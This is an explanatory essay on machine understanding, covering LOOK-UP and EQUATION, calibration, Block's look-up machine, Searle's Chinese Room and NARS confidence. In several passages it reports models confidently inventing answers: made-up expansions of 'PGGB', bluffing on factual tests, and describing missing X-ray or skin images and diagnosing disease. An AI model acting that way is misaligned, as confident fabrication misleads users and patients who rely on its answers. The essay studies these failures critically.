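# Measuring understanding in machines: confidence, practised skill and tests of understanding

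## What is the difference between being right, being sure and understanding?

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and artificial intelligence researchers study machine understanding, that is, whether a computer system can understand anything and how anyone could tell. The usual starting point is that to understand something is to grasp how its parts depend on one another. For example, a mechanic who understands an engine can trace a rattle to its cause, while a driver who has only memorised the warning lights cannot. Philosophers disagree about what this grasp consists of, but they agree that it is always a grasp of something, called the target of understanding, such as a language, a game, a patient or the way objects fall.

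Being right, being sure and understanding are easy to confuse because a system that understands its target will usually answer correctly and have good reason to be sure of its answers. But a system can also give correct and confident answers without understanding, as a pair of very simple programs shows.

### Two ways to predict a fall

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review that brings together cognitive science, philosophy and computer science, describes two hypothetical programs, LOOK-UP and EQUATION. Given a number of seconds, both output how far an object has fallen. LOOK-UP finds the matching row in a table of measured falls, which has a row for 1 second, a row for 2 seconds and so on. EQUATION holds no measurements and computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second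 squared near the Earth's surface.

On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. These figures are their task success, the share of set tasks that a system gets right. The table does better because measurements of real falls include the slowing effect of air. Newton's formula, in this simple form, leaves that effect out, so it overshoots wherever drag matters.

If both programs are asked about 2.5 seconds, a time missing from the table, EQUATION squares 2.5 to get 6.25, multiplies by 4.9 and returns 30.6 metres, which is very nearly correct for a steel ball. LOOK-UP returns nothing. A programmer could patch it to average the rows on either side. For a ball heavy enough that air resistance is negligible, those rows give 19.6 metres at 2 seconds and 44.1 metres at 3 seconds, so the average is 31.9 metres, more than a metre too far. The patch assumes that the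 ball covers equal distances in equal times, whereas a falling ball speeds up. More rows would shrink the error but would not correct that assumption. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, EQUATION would need one new number, while LOOK-UP would need a new table of measurements made there.

None of this is visible in the two scores, because each score is an average over the questions the tester chose. A tester who asked only about whole seconds would always rank the table first.

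Chen and colleagues leave out confidence, meaning a system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. One line of code could add it to their example. Suppose LOOK-UP printed "83% sure" beside every answer and EQUATION printed "76% sure". Both would be calibrated, meaning that each figure exactly matches the share of the program's answers that are correct over the whole test. Yet neither figure depends on anything about falling bodies. LOOK-UP would print "83% sure" even beside its mistaken 31.9 metres, and changing the figure to 99% would not change any distance in its table. A better confidence figure would drop when the table has no matching row, which would usefully warn users but would not help them work out how far the ball falls.

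So LOOK-UP succeeds more often and, on these figures, has higher confidence, while EQUATION has the relation between time and distance. People who accept all the numbers so far can still disagree about whether having that relation amounts to understanding.

### What constitutes understanding and what is evidence of it

Chen and colleagues present the disagreement through two imaginary scientists. Dr Benchmark holds that performance on the test is at least part of what understanding is, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Decode holds that the score is an indirect sign of something inside the system. On that view, EQUATION has the deeper understanding, because its formula captures something about how the distances arise.

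They differ over what constitutes understanding and what is only evidence of it. Crossing the line first constitutes winning a sprint, so once the judges have established who crossed first, there is nothing more to discover about who won. A high temperature is often good evidence of an infection, but a doctor may find that the patient has heatstroke instead. If performance constitutes understanding, we can misjudge a machine only by testing too little of its performance. But if performance is evidence, we could be wrong even about a machine with a flawless record, because something other than understanding might have produced it.

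Dr Benchmark may decide that the ability worth having includes handling times that aren't in the table, add 2.5 seconds to the test and change the verdict to EQUATION. Dr Decode may treat the same result as a clue that the program contains a formula, and then check by reading the code. They now agree, but for different reasons, and their agreement is fragile. If LOOK-UP had a row for every thousandth of a second, its answers would be almost impossible to tell apart from a formula's. Dr Benchmark would then have little reason to prefer EQUATION, while Dr Decode could still point to the formula in its code. The philosopher Ned Block raised a similar worry about intelligence in 1981, suggesting that a system built from look-up tables might mimic it while understanding nothing.

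In people, a high exam score is usually such good evidence of understanding that the difference between the two is easy to miss. A high score in the American bar exam counts towards a licence to practise law, and few people ask whether the score is legal understanding or a sign of it. In a human candidate, it tends to come with years of study and an ability to handle cases that were not in the exam. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored within the top 10%. As Chen and colleagues point out, that score reflects no experience of legal work and may not reflect the general ability that it indicates in people. It may still be right to infer understanding from the model's score, but that inference needs its own evidence and cannot rely on the evidence from people.

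It also helps to specify the system and the target. Whether LOOK-UP understands physics is nearly impossible to answer, but whether it understands how far objects like these fall, on Earth, at the listed times is at least a fair question. The case for saying that it does seems stronger for this narrower target, since the table's entries record real falls. Chen and colleagues do not defend a single account of understanding, and their example does not settle which scientist is right.

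### Facts and skills

EQUATION runs its formula but cannot state it. Many pupils, by contrast, can recite "half g t squared" but then go wrong on the first exercise. Psychologists distinguish declarative knowledge, which is stored as facts that a person can retrieve and state, from procedural knowledge, which is stored as ways of acting that a person can use without retrieving the facts.

People can type accurately without being able to report where many of the keys are. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Kristy Snyder, Gordon Logan and colleagues gave 100 people a short typing test, then 80 seconds to fill in the letters on a blank keyboard. On average, they typed 72 words a minute with 94% accuracy but placed only 15 of the 26 letters correctly.

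Typists might memorise the keyboard when they first learn to type and forget it later. To test this, the team had 24 skilled typists learn a different layout, the Dvorak, and tested them once they were reasonably proficient. They placed only 17 letters, even though they had learned the layout recently. Snyder and Logan's group concluded that typists may never memorise the positions at all. That would be a problem for any theory in which practice always begins with stated facts and turns them into skill.

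Procedural knowledge includes mental skills as well as physical ones. *Cognitive foundations of organizational learning* counts an interpreter's simultaneous translation as procedural knowledge, and a pharmacist's memory of drugs and their effects as declarative. Neither kind of knowledge determines by definition whether someone understands. The pupil who recites the formula and the pupil who gets every exercise right may both have no idea why the time is squared.

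### How a language model learns

Most current arguments about machine understanding concern large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections, called weights, which are set by training rather than by hand.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that software first cuts text into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words; one common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure compares this output with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that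 token more probable. Developers repeat this step over an enormous quantity of text, and the resulting model can handle a vast range of tasks it wasn't specifically trained for.

A model's output probabilities measure how likely each token is to come next, though they are easy to mistake for confidence in the answer. For example, a model continuing "After 2.5 seconds the ball has fallen" might give 40% to "about", 20% to "30" and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. The 40% is not the chance that the finished answer will be correct, which is spread over many different wordings. Getting from these probabilities to confidence in the sense used above takes further work.

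A known weakness of prediction is that it "optimizes plausibility, not correctness", as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for, and none replied that it did not know. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, DeepSeek's model offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund.

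Many later stages of training use reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model produces an output, the output receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes for mathematics and computer code, where answers can be verified.

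*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows most plainly how reinforcement learning differs from prediction. The researchers took a model that had already learned to predict text and gave it problems with known answers. Apart from a required layout, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, not on the steps leading to it. The model's average score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches, though nobody had given it examples of either to copy. Prediction trains a model to match text that somebody wrote, whereas this training rewarded correct answers without providing a text to match. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, all major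 general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, so "it only predicts the next word" is a poor description of how they are trained.

A reward of this kind measures task success, though. The procedure aims to raise success, so Dr Decode cannot tell from a rise alone what has changed inside. Scoring rules can also favour bluffing. Kalai and colleagues report that on a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini attempted nearly every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, for which the test gave no credit.

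### What hangs on it in practice

Medicine already has a case in which the three properties come apart. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, put 200 questions about images to leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 among them, and left the images out. A typical question asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". On average the models described the missing image, with no expression of doubt, more than 60% of the time. (Confidence here is a matter of wording. Nobody asked the models for a percentage.)

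Without the images, four models also kept an average of 70–80% of their usual accuracy across six standard tests of visual understanding. Some of that is luck, since one of the tests consists of yes-or-no questions and random guessing would get about half of them right. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays, with every X-ray removed. On questions held back from training, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, which luck does not explain.

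That model learned how people write questions about chest X-rays. Even Dr Benchmark has no reason to credit it with understanding X-rays, because a test that a system can pass without seeing the images does not measure how well it reads them. The study shows that these scores could not distinguish a model that was reading the scan from one that was reading only the question. It does not show that the leading models never use images, and it explicitly disclaims that conclusion.

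When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from images that did not exist, its answers leaned towards disease, with heart attacks and melanoma among the common findings. If a patient's skin photograph failed to upload, the model could diagnose cancer in the same confident wording it would use if the photograph had arrived.

Other decisions depend on what people mean by "understanding". Chen and colleagues consider a chatbot that offers therapy and a more controversial system that can prescribe drugs for anxiety. Regulators, doctors and patients might accept the same test results and still disagree about whether to allow such a system, because some count good performance as understanding anxiety and others do not. For many tools the issue hardly arises. LOOK-UP is the better choice for anyone who only needs the distances in its table, because it is more accurate.

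A physics tutor is a harder case. Suppose a pupil is asked how far an object falls in 2.5 seconds and answers 31.9 metres. A tutor built like LOOK-UP, with a row added for that question, can mark the answer wrong and supply the right one. To help the pupil, it would have to work out that they had averaged the distances for 2 and 3 seconds, and explain why averaging gives the wrong distance for something that is speeding up.

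## What does understanding consist of?

The pupil in that lesson could simply take the tutor's word. If the tutor says that averaging fails because the object is speeding up, the pupil gains a true belief and a good reason to hold it, since physics tutors are usually right about physics. Most philosophers would call that knowledge. But the pupil may still not see what speeding up has to do with averages, and may later make the same mistake about a braking car.

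### Knowing that something is so and understanding why

In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, Grimm (2006) describes a driver whose Volkswagen starts one day with all its gauges dead. A mechanic blames a bad ignition switch. The driver now has an excellent reason to believe this, but cannot see how a switch could disable the gauges, and more facts of the same sort may not help. Similarly, a student can accept every step of a proof on a teacher's word and still not see how the theorem depends on the steps.

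Philosophers usually say that the driver and the student fail to "grasp" the connection, but the word alone explains little. Drawing on James Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003), Grimm says that to grasp a connection is to be able to answer "what if things had been different?" questions. A mechanic can say whether the radio should be dead too, or whether a new fuse would bring back the speedometer. The driver can say only that the gauges would have worked if the switch had been sound. A reviewer of Grimm's paper objected that even this answer counts for something, so perhaps the driver understands a little, and Grimm was sympathetic to the objection.

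Woodward's questions also show the limits of EQUATION, the falling-body program that uses the formula. It can handle a longer fall or weaker gravity, but for a feather it returns the distance a steel ball would fall.

Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, describes a way to express the gap between knowing why and understanding why in logical notation. Let t : F mean that t explains the fire, and let K mean that a person knows what follows. A child who has heard that faulty wiring burned down a house knows why it burned, because there is some explanation that the child knows to be right: ∃t K(t : F). Understanding why also requires knowing an explanation, s, of how the wiring explains the fire, for example that a damaged wire can get hot enough to set wood alight: ∃s ∃t K(s : (t : F)). The notation shows that the child lacks an explanation of the explanation. It does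 not fully capture grasping, because the child could also take s on trust.

Understanding might be the ability to answer such questions. Or people might have this ability because they have a mental model of how the parts depend on one another, and understanding might be that model. Chen and colleagues divide accounts of understanding into these two kinds, ability-based and model-based.

### Understanding as ability

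On an ability-based account, a system understands something if it can do the right things with it, whatever goes on inside. Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word lies in its use leads naturally to this view. A person understands "bottle" if they can use the word appropriately in different situations, whether or not they have a picture of a bottle in their head. Other philosophers define understanding by other abilities, such as making predictions, solving problems or weighing rival explanations.

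A good reason to look only at abilities is that it guards against prejudice. Ned Block rejects the account, but his *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) illustrates the point. Suppose we meet Martians who hold conversations, do business and enjoy films as we do, and psychologists then find that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. Block writes that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent.

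Whether EQUATION understands more than LOOK-UP depends on which ability understanding requires. The two programs can behave identically at times in the table, but if understanding requires generalisation, here meaning success at times not in the table, then EQUATION understands something that LOOK-UP does not.

But an ability always covers more cases than the tests that reveal it, and somebody has to decide how many more. Chen and colleagues ask what we should conclude from EQUATION's good predictions in a vacuum. It might understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Further tests would narrow this down but never settle it completely. The code would quickly show that the formula has no term for air, which is one reason researchers who care about abilities still look inside the systems they test.

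### Block's look-up machine

Block begins his argument against the ability-based account by supposing that a machine has every conversational ability anyone could ask for. He is discussing intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever. He attacks the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks.

The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines a team of programmers who list all those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by asking themselves what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is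 up. The argument then runs:

1. If the capacity to reply sensibly to anything is enough for intelligence, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The machine has the capacity, because its list contains a sensible reply to whatever the judge might type.
3. The machine is not intelligent. It only looks things up, and a programmer thought of every clever remark it prints.
4. So the capacity is not enough, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

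An obvious complaint is that nobody could build such a machine. Block does the arithmetic himself. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation uses a hundred of them, the list would need (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that a definition has to cover every possible case, so a possible counterexample is enough to refute it. That seems right against anyone who offers the capacity as a definition. It is much less of a threat to someone who treats good conversation as evidence of intelligence, because a real machine that talks sensibly for an hour can hardly be doing it by looking up whole conversations. (Block suspects that a smaller table and some tricks might match what most people would manage.)

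Defenders of the ability-based account could also require the system to produce its replies without such an explosion in the resources it needs. But this condition concerns what happens inside the system, so Block counts adding it as giving up the account.

The remaining claim is that the machine is not intelligent. Someone might say that a machine that never gives a foolish answer counts as intelligent, and that Block is just changing the word's meaning. He answers with the story of Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves and playing them against the other. When we find out, we stop crediting Jones with the brilliance, without changing what "brilliant" means.

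If Block's argument succeeds, intelligence cannot consist only of a set of abilities, however wide. The reasoning applies fairly easily to understanding too, and Block mentions a person who memorises replies in Chinese but understands only English. He says only that the machine lacks "richness" of information processing, and wishes he could say more. He does not rule out computers, since a machine with its own ways of learning and solving problems might have this richness.

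### Understanding as having the right model

On a model-based account, such as Dr Decode's, the look-up machine lacks the right internal representation or the right procedure for using it. The great attraction of this view is that it explains what is wrong with a table even when the table gives perfect answers. LOOK-UP still lacks the relation that EQUATION's formula represents.

Jonathan Kvanvig gives a version of this for people in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), where he says that what matters is "the internal seeing or appreciating of explanatory relationships in a body of information" (quoted by Grimm). Kvanvig means connections between a person's beliefs, and it is controversial whether present AI systems have beliefs. Chen and colleagues suggest that representations with similar content could take the place of beliefs.

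In *Understanding as knowledge of causes* (2014), Grimm argues that we grasp causal relationships in the world rather than propositions about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a map of Manhattan. A visitor uses the map to grasp how the streets are laid out, but comes to understand the streets rather than the map. Similarly, EQUATION's formula would be its means of understanding falls, and the falls would be what it understood.

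It is hard to say which internal properties understanding consists of, and harder still to find them in a system with billions of connections. Even with perfect instruments, finding an internal model seems not to be enough to show that someone understands something if the model doesn't reliably guide their behaviour. If a brain scan revealed that someone's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation, but the person regularly misapplied it, we would hesitate to say that they understand the law.

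Daniel Wilkenfeld's account of understanding combines a model with the ability to use it. In *Understanding as Compression*, he compares himself with students who have just crammed for a logic exam. They may have memorised a derivation of twenty or thirty steps that he could not recite, but he can rebuild it from a few basic facts and rules. He also remembers a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step. On this account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate representation.

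Wilkenfeld borrows minimum description length, a measure of compression, from statistics. It is the length of a general rule plus the length of whatever else is needed to recover the data with that rule: L(rule) + L(data, given the rule). A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 can be described in a few words. A hundred measured falls can be reduced to EQUATION's formula plus a correction for each fall slowed by air, which should be shorter than the full table as long as the corrections are small. The formula also gives distances for any number of other times, so EQUATION does much better on this measure.

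Computers compress files all the time, however, and a program that shortens a proof by spotting repeated symbols does not seem to understand the proof. Wilkenfeld replies that he is describing understanding in persons, who could rarely use that kind of compression. This is reasonable for people, but it leaves open which kinds of compression should count as understanding in a machine.

### Does a model have to be true?

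EQUATION's formula is strictly false of any object that falls through air. That matters if understanding has to be true, as both Kvanvig and Grimm hold. Grimm imagines that you find a warm refrigerator with its plug pulled out and think you understand why it stopped. In fact it short-circuited, and somebody unplugged it for fear of fire. You did not understand why it stopped, however clearly the pulled plug seemed to explain it.

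Elgin (2007), in *Understanding and The Facts*, argues that this requirement is too strict, because science relies on idealisations and models that are not literally true, and we still credit scientists with understanding. A physicist who works with frictionless planes is not making the same kind of mistake as the person with the refrigerator. Defenders of the truth requirement reply that the false part of an idealisation is not what makes it helpful. For example, leaving out air may help by drawing attention to the fact that air makes very little difference to a steel ball over a short drop.

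Both sides can therefore accept that EQUATION's formula helps with steel balls without having to accept that it helps with feathers. A cruder standard, requiring every part of a model to be accurate, would rank LOOK-UP's measured distances above the formula. That is odd, because LOOK-UP can do so little with them.

### Searle's Chinese Room

John Searle's argument goes further than Block's because he applies it to programs that contain models. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, discusses a program by the computer scientist Roger Schank that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story does not say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could give the expected answer because it had a representation of what normally happens in restaurants. Searle asks whether such a program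 literally understands the story.

He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and handing other symbols back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he returns answers. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from those of a native speaker. The steps of the argument are:

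1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program, since he does everything with the symbols that a computer would do.
3. Searle does not understand a word of Chinese.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding, and a computer that has nothing more than the program does not understand either.

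According to the best-known objection, the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. If his critics say that there are now two systems in his head, he replies that the one that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the other knows only which squiggle follows which.

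Searle's most persistent critics have been functionalists, who define mental states by their causes, their effects and their relations to one another. One of them, Daniel Dennett, complained in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Searle had misunderstood the systems reply, and that his dismissive remark about "bits of paper" showed this. The memorising argument does have a gap. Searle infers that because he does not understand Chinese, the system, which is part of him, cannot understand it either. But parts often have properties that the whole lacks, so he needs a reason why understanding is different. The systems reply, however, does not show that the system understands. As Searle says, the main grounds for thinking it does are that it runs the program and gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether those are enough.

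If Searle's argument succeeds, it defeats both the ability-based account and any model-based account on which the model is simply part of a program. EQUATION would then understand no more than LOOK-UP, because someone could work through its formula without knowing that d stands for distance. Searle still accepts that machines can think, since he says we are such machines ourselves. He says an artificial machine could understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and he leaves it to science to discover which materials have those powers.

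### The right history

Some of Searle's critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle replied that this would not produce understanding, because he could be inside the robot too, shuffling symbols without knowing that they came from the camera. But he noted that his critics had implicitly conceded that handling symbols is not enough, and that a system also needs some causal connection with what the symbols stand for.

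Chen and colleagues treat such a connection as a requirement that could be added to either account, so that the system must have acquired its model or its abilities through the right sort of contact with the target. For example, an image classifier's label "class 949" is about strawberries because the training pictures were of strawberries and the people who sorted them meant strawberries. Some philosophers argue that language models can similarly refer to Napoleon through the people who wrote their training texts. Others reply that this link is too weak if the model lacks senses, or lacks the intention to communicate.

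The requirement looks most plausible when nothing else could settle whether something is understood. Suppose an AI therapist has had many conversations with a patient called Alex. Another Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same state. We may be inclined to say that the therapist understands only the first Alex, even though its model and abilities fit both equally well. In an example from Grimm, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an accurate book about the Comanches. Grimm says a reader might follow the story perfectly but would not understand anything about the actual Comanches.

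Kvanvig disagrees. In his own example, a reader happens to pick up an accurate history of the Comanches when most other books on the subject are full of errors. He argues that the reader was too lucky to have knowledge but does understand why the Comanches dominated the southern plains. For Kvanvig, a person who has true beliefs can understand something no matter how lucky they were to get those beliefs.

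Grimm thinks this confuses two kinds of luck. A reader whose book was made up and happened to be right has neither knowledge nor understanding, but a reader who happened to choose a careful historian's book may well have both. He supports this with a case from the philosopher John Hawthorne, in which six children look up the capital of Austria in six books, only one of which is right. People asked which child knows the capital tend to pick the one with the correct book. Grimm's distinction seems to explain the cases better than Kvanvig's rule, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that studies of ordinary judgements about luck and understanding have had mixed results.

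LOOK-UP does better on this requirement than on any other, if its entries are real measurements. It might then understand how far certain objects fall in certain times, but hardly gravity. A random number generator that happened to produce the same table would not understand even that. Nobody has specified where EQUATION's formula came from, but it almost certainly goes back to measurements. If so, EQUATION could arguably understand something broader, such as gravity itself.

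If understanding depends on a system's history, two systems could be identical in every detail and yet differ in what they understand, and examining them would not reveal the difference. It is also unclear how long the chain connecting a system to the world can be before it no longer counts towards understanding.

### Does understanding have to feel like something?

Chen and colleagues illustrate the requirement of subjective experience with an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner. A mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is means that the girl has not experienced it, even if she can define the word. The requirement is most convincing for understanding other people. Perhaps nobody can really understand a friend's grief without some experience of grief.

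Pepperell (2022), in *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?*, uses the puzzle of finding a word that goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". You feel a mild tension while you search, then a small burst of pleasure when "cheese" comes to mind and the three words suddenly belong together. Pepperell hypothesises that such experiences partly explain why people cope better than machines with hard or unfamiliar cases, and why they genuinely appreciate meaning. In this account, the prospect of that pleasure motivates effort and strengthens learning. Consciousness also allows someone to hold several different ideas together without losing the differences between them.

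As evidence, Pepperell cites a study in which researchers sent a magnetic pulse into people's brains and measured the response. More conscious people showed more varied and more connected activity, and the measure could pick out patients in a vegetative state. The study links consciousness with a certain pattern of brain activity, but Pepperell accepts that it does not prove a causal link and that the hypothesis still needs testing. The machines in the comparison were mostly language and image systems from 2022 or earlier. If later systems handle hard cases better without anyone having to make them conscious, that part of the argument weakens.

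A functionalist has a more basic objection. Motivating effort and holding ideas together are both functions, and any state that performed them would bring the same benefits. If experience adds something beyond these functions, that addition cannot explain the better performance. According to Block, some functionalists would still regard their best friend as intelligent if they discovered that a crowd of tiny people operated him from inside, because his actual and potential behaviour would be the same. Block's look-up machine is a problem for that defence. But functionalists need not say that only behaviour matters. They can deny that the machine is intelligent on the grounds that its table has nothing like the network of interacting states that a mind has.

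That reply does not address Pepperell's other claim, that there is no genuine appreciation of meaning without consciousness. On this point the two sides are close to simply disagreeing. Pepperell allows that systems may not need consciousness for what the article calls artificial understanding, which covers tasks such as classifying images and answering questions about a text, but says that reproducing human understanding in a machine may require it.

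The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. People often feel sure that they know how a helicopter gets its lift when they don't. The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience might be a cause of understanding rather than a part of it. Perhaps only someone who has been in love can form an accurate model of love, but the understanding would be the model itself. Requiring experience for understanding would also be hard to apply, because there is no generally accepted way to measure experience. Nor would it help to choose between LOOK-UP and EQUATION, since presumably neither program feels anything.

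### Degrees of understanding

People say both that somebody "simply doesn't understand" and that one person understands better than another. Hubert and Malfatti (2023) point out in *Towards Ideal Understanding* that these fit together if there is a minimum that counts as understanding, with plenty of room for improvement above it. Searle says that he understands English stories well, French ones less well, German ones still less, and Chinese ones not at all. He thinks a computer has no understanding, rather than partial understanding like his of German, so the fact that understanding comes in degrees does not support the claim that computers understand.

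The standard can also shift with the setting. Wei notes that a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round may count as understanding the Earth's orbit by the standards of a classroom, but not by those of an astrophysics seminar. Wei represents these standards with numbered levels, from a minimal grasp, through everyday and scientific understanding, to an ideal that meets every finite level. On this account, one person can understand better than another why something is so, as long as the comparison concerns the same fact.

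Accounts differ on what makes understanding deeper. On an ability-based account, it is better or broader performance, such as coping with unfamiliar conditions or answering more "what if" questions. On a model-based account, it may be a model whose principles are more fundamental. Newton's laws of motion give a deeper model of the planets than Kepler's laws, because Kepler's can be derived from them. Wilkenfeld's account defines understanding in comparative terms. In his example, his six-year-old daughter knows that he was late because a meeting ran long, but his wife, who has sat through such meetings, can work out much more from the same few words.

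The added requirements can also be met to different degrees. A system that has received pictures of strawberries as well as descriptions has a more direct connection with strawberries, and a person who has eaten them has a richer experience to draw on. These scales can produce different rankings. Developers often train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". If the student matched the teacher on every task, they would rank equally on an ability-based account, but someone who cares about history might rank the student lower because its contact with the world came through the teacher.

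## What does a machine's confidence tell us?

Someone using a chatbot usually cannot inspect its internal model or trace its history. They see an answer and, sometimes, a statement of how sure the system is. Whether high confidence is a sign of understanding depends partly on where the confidence figure comes from, and researchers get such figures from language models in at least three ways.

### Three signals

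Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate ways of measuring a model's confidence with the film *Fight Club*, which David Fincher directed. One way is to give the model the text "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and measure the probability that the next token is "True". If it is 75%, the researcher takes the model to be 75% confident that Fincher directed the film. The true-or-false format is convenient because the answer is a single token, whereas in free text the probability is spread over many wordings.

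A researcher can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 95 out of 100 name Fincher, the model's confidence in Fincher is about 95%. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is about 40%. Finally, the researcher can ask the model how confident it is and accept the figure it gives, which is called verbal confidence.

A stated figure is itself a piece of generated text, so the model may write 75% on one occasion and 90% on the next. Agreement between answers depends on a setting called temperature. The model gives every token a score, x, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

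p(token) = e^(x/T) ÷ the sum of e^(x/T) over all tokens

Here T is the temperature. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and one scores a point higher than the other. At a temperature of 1, the model gives the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 88%, and at 2 it is 62%, although the model itself has not changed. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature that developers used in training, typically 1, and sampling from all tokens rather than only the most likely few. They add that even then, nobody has explained why the spread of answers should match a degree of confidence.

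### Confidence as an amount of evidence

"Confidence" has a different meaning in NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, which the computer scientist Pei Wang designed to reason with limited knowledge and time. In *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, Wang (2001) compares a system that has seen one crow with a system that has seen 10,000. In both cases, 100% of the crows were black, but the first system has much less evidence.

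NARS attaches two numbers to a statement such as "crows are black". The frequency is f = w⁺/w, where w is the total amount of evidence and w⁺ is the amount that supports the statement. The confidence is c = w/(w + k), where k is a positive constant, normally 1, that sets how much future evidence the system takes into account. With k = 1, one crow gives a confidence of 0.5, nine give 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, and 10,000 give 0.9999. The confidence never reaches 1 for anything learned from experience.

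The NARS confidence formula does not depend on which way the evidence points, so a confidence of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of being right. If all nine crows had been white, the confidence would still be 0.9, but the frequency would be 0. *Measurements of Uncertainty*, a page of Temple University course notes on artificial general intelligence, warns that high confidence means a statement is less sensitive to new evidence, not that it is closer to reality.

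To bet on a statement, NARS combines the two numbers into an expectation, e = c × (f − ½) + ½. This is 0.75 after one black crow, 0.95 after nine and 0.05 after nine white ones. The expectation is the closest thing in NARS to the percentage a chatbot states, and neither shows how much evidence is behind it. A system may state 50% after watching a coin land heads in half of a thousand tosses, or because it has no evidence at all. Wang (2011) argues that a single degree of belief lacks the information needed to revise it, which matters for any system that updates its probabilities with experience.

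But more evidence does not bring a machine any closer to understanding than a higher percentage does. If every row of LOOK-UP's table of falls were based on a thousand careful measurements, its confidence in each row would be above 0.999. It still could not give an answer for 2.5 seconds, because the table has no row for that time.

### Measuring calibration

A language model's confidence figures are useful only if they match how often it is right. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, a researcher sorts answers into groups, or bins, with similar confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are correct:

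ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of the bin's answers that are correct, and conf(b) is the bin's average confidence. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The first bin's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.2, and it holds half the answers, so it contributes 0.1. The second bin's confidence equals its accuracy, so it contributes nothing, and the ECE is 0.1.

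The system could bring this down to zero by ignoring the questions and always reporting 65% confidence. It would then be perfectly calibrated, because 130 of its 200 answers are right. A weather forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days can do the same by announcing a 30% chance of rain every morning without looking at the sky. LOOK-UP's "83% sure" was a forecast of this kind. Such forecasts match the base rate, the overall share of cases that turn out a certain way, but don't distinguish one case from another.

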